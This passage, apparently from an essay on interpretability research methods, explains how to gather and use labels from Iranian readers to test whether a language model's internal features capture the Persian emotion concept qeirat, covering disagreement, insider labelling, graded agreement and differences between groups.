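The test depends on the Persian judgements, and Iranians won't all judge the same way. In a 1992 article summarised on NSM Approach, Wierzbicka rejects the idea that emotion concepts have fuzzy boundaries. If she is right, readers who disagree about a story have either understood it differently or attached different concepts to the same word. But if the boundaries are fuzzy, the disagreement may be part of the concept, and a model that answered confidently in every case would misrepresent it.

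Some disagreement is about values rather than about the concept. A woman in Tehran may think that no husband should feel wronged when a stranger insults his wife, and still know when people around her would expect him to. The labelling form should therefore ask both whether most people in her community would say that he was wronged and whether she thinks so herself. The first answer is better evidence about the local concept, while the second shows how far readers accept it, so that the researcher doesn't treat the norm as everyone's opinion.

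For the same reason, a single expert or another language model shouldn't supply the labels. Peeters considers assessment by cultural insiders one of the ultimate tests of an explication, and labels for a local concept need that check too. The team that studied qeirat regularly consulted Iranians outside the team about the wording of its questions, according to the Association for Psychological Science article. The people who write the stories shouldn't label them, because they know which answer they intended.

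The researcher should also keep each reader's answer in the labels. Suppose 20 Iranians read each story. If 19 of them say that someone wronged the main character, a classifier that disagrees has made a mistake. If only 11 do, a classifier that disagrees may not be wrong, and labeling the story "yes" would add noise. The researcher can test the classifier's yes/no boundary on the clear stories, then check whether its scores on the others rise with the share of readers who say "yes".

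How often the readers agree with each other also sets a standard for the probe's score. If a typical Iranian reader agrees with the majority of the others on 82% of stories, a probe that scores 80% is doing about as well as a reader. Someone who expected 100% might wrongly conclude that the model lacks the concept.

Averages could still hide differences between groups. Women and men, religious and secular people, or residents of Tehran and of a small town might draw the boundary in different places, even if each group is fairly consistent. The researcher should recruit enough readers from each group to compare them and run the test separately with each group's labels. Persian speakers in Afghanistan and Tajikistan would need their own stories as well as their own labels. The test might show that a model's features follow the boundary older men draw but not the one younger women draw, in which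 case the model would lack the concept as those women understand it.
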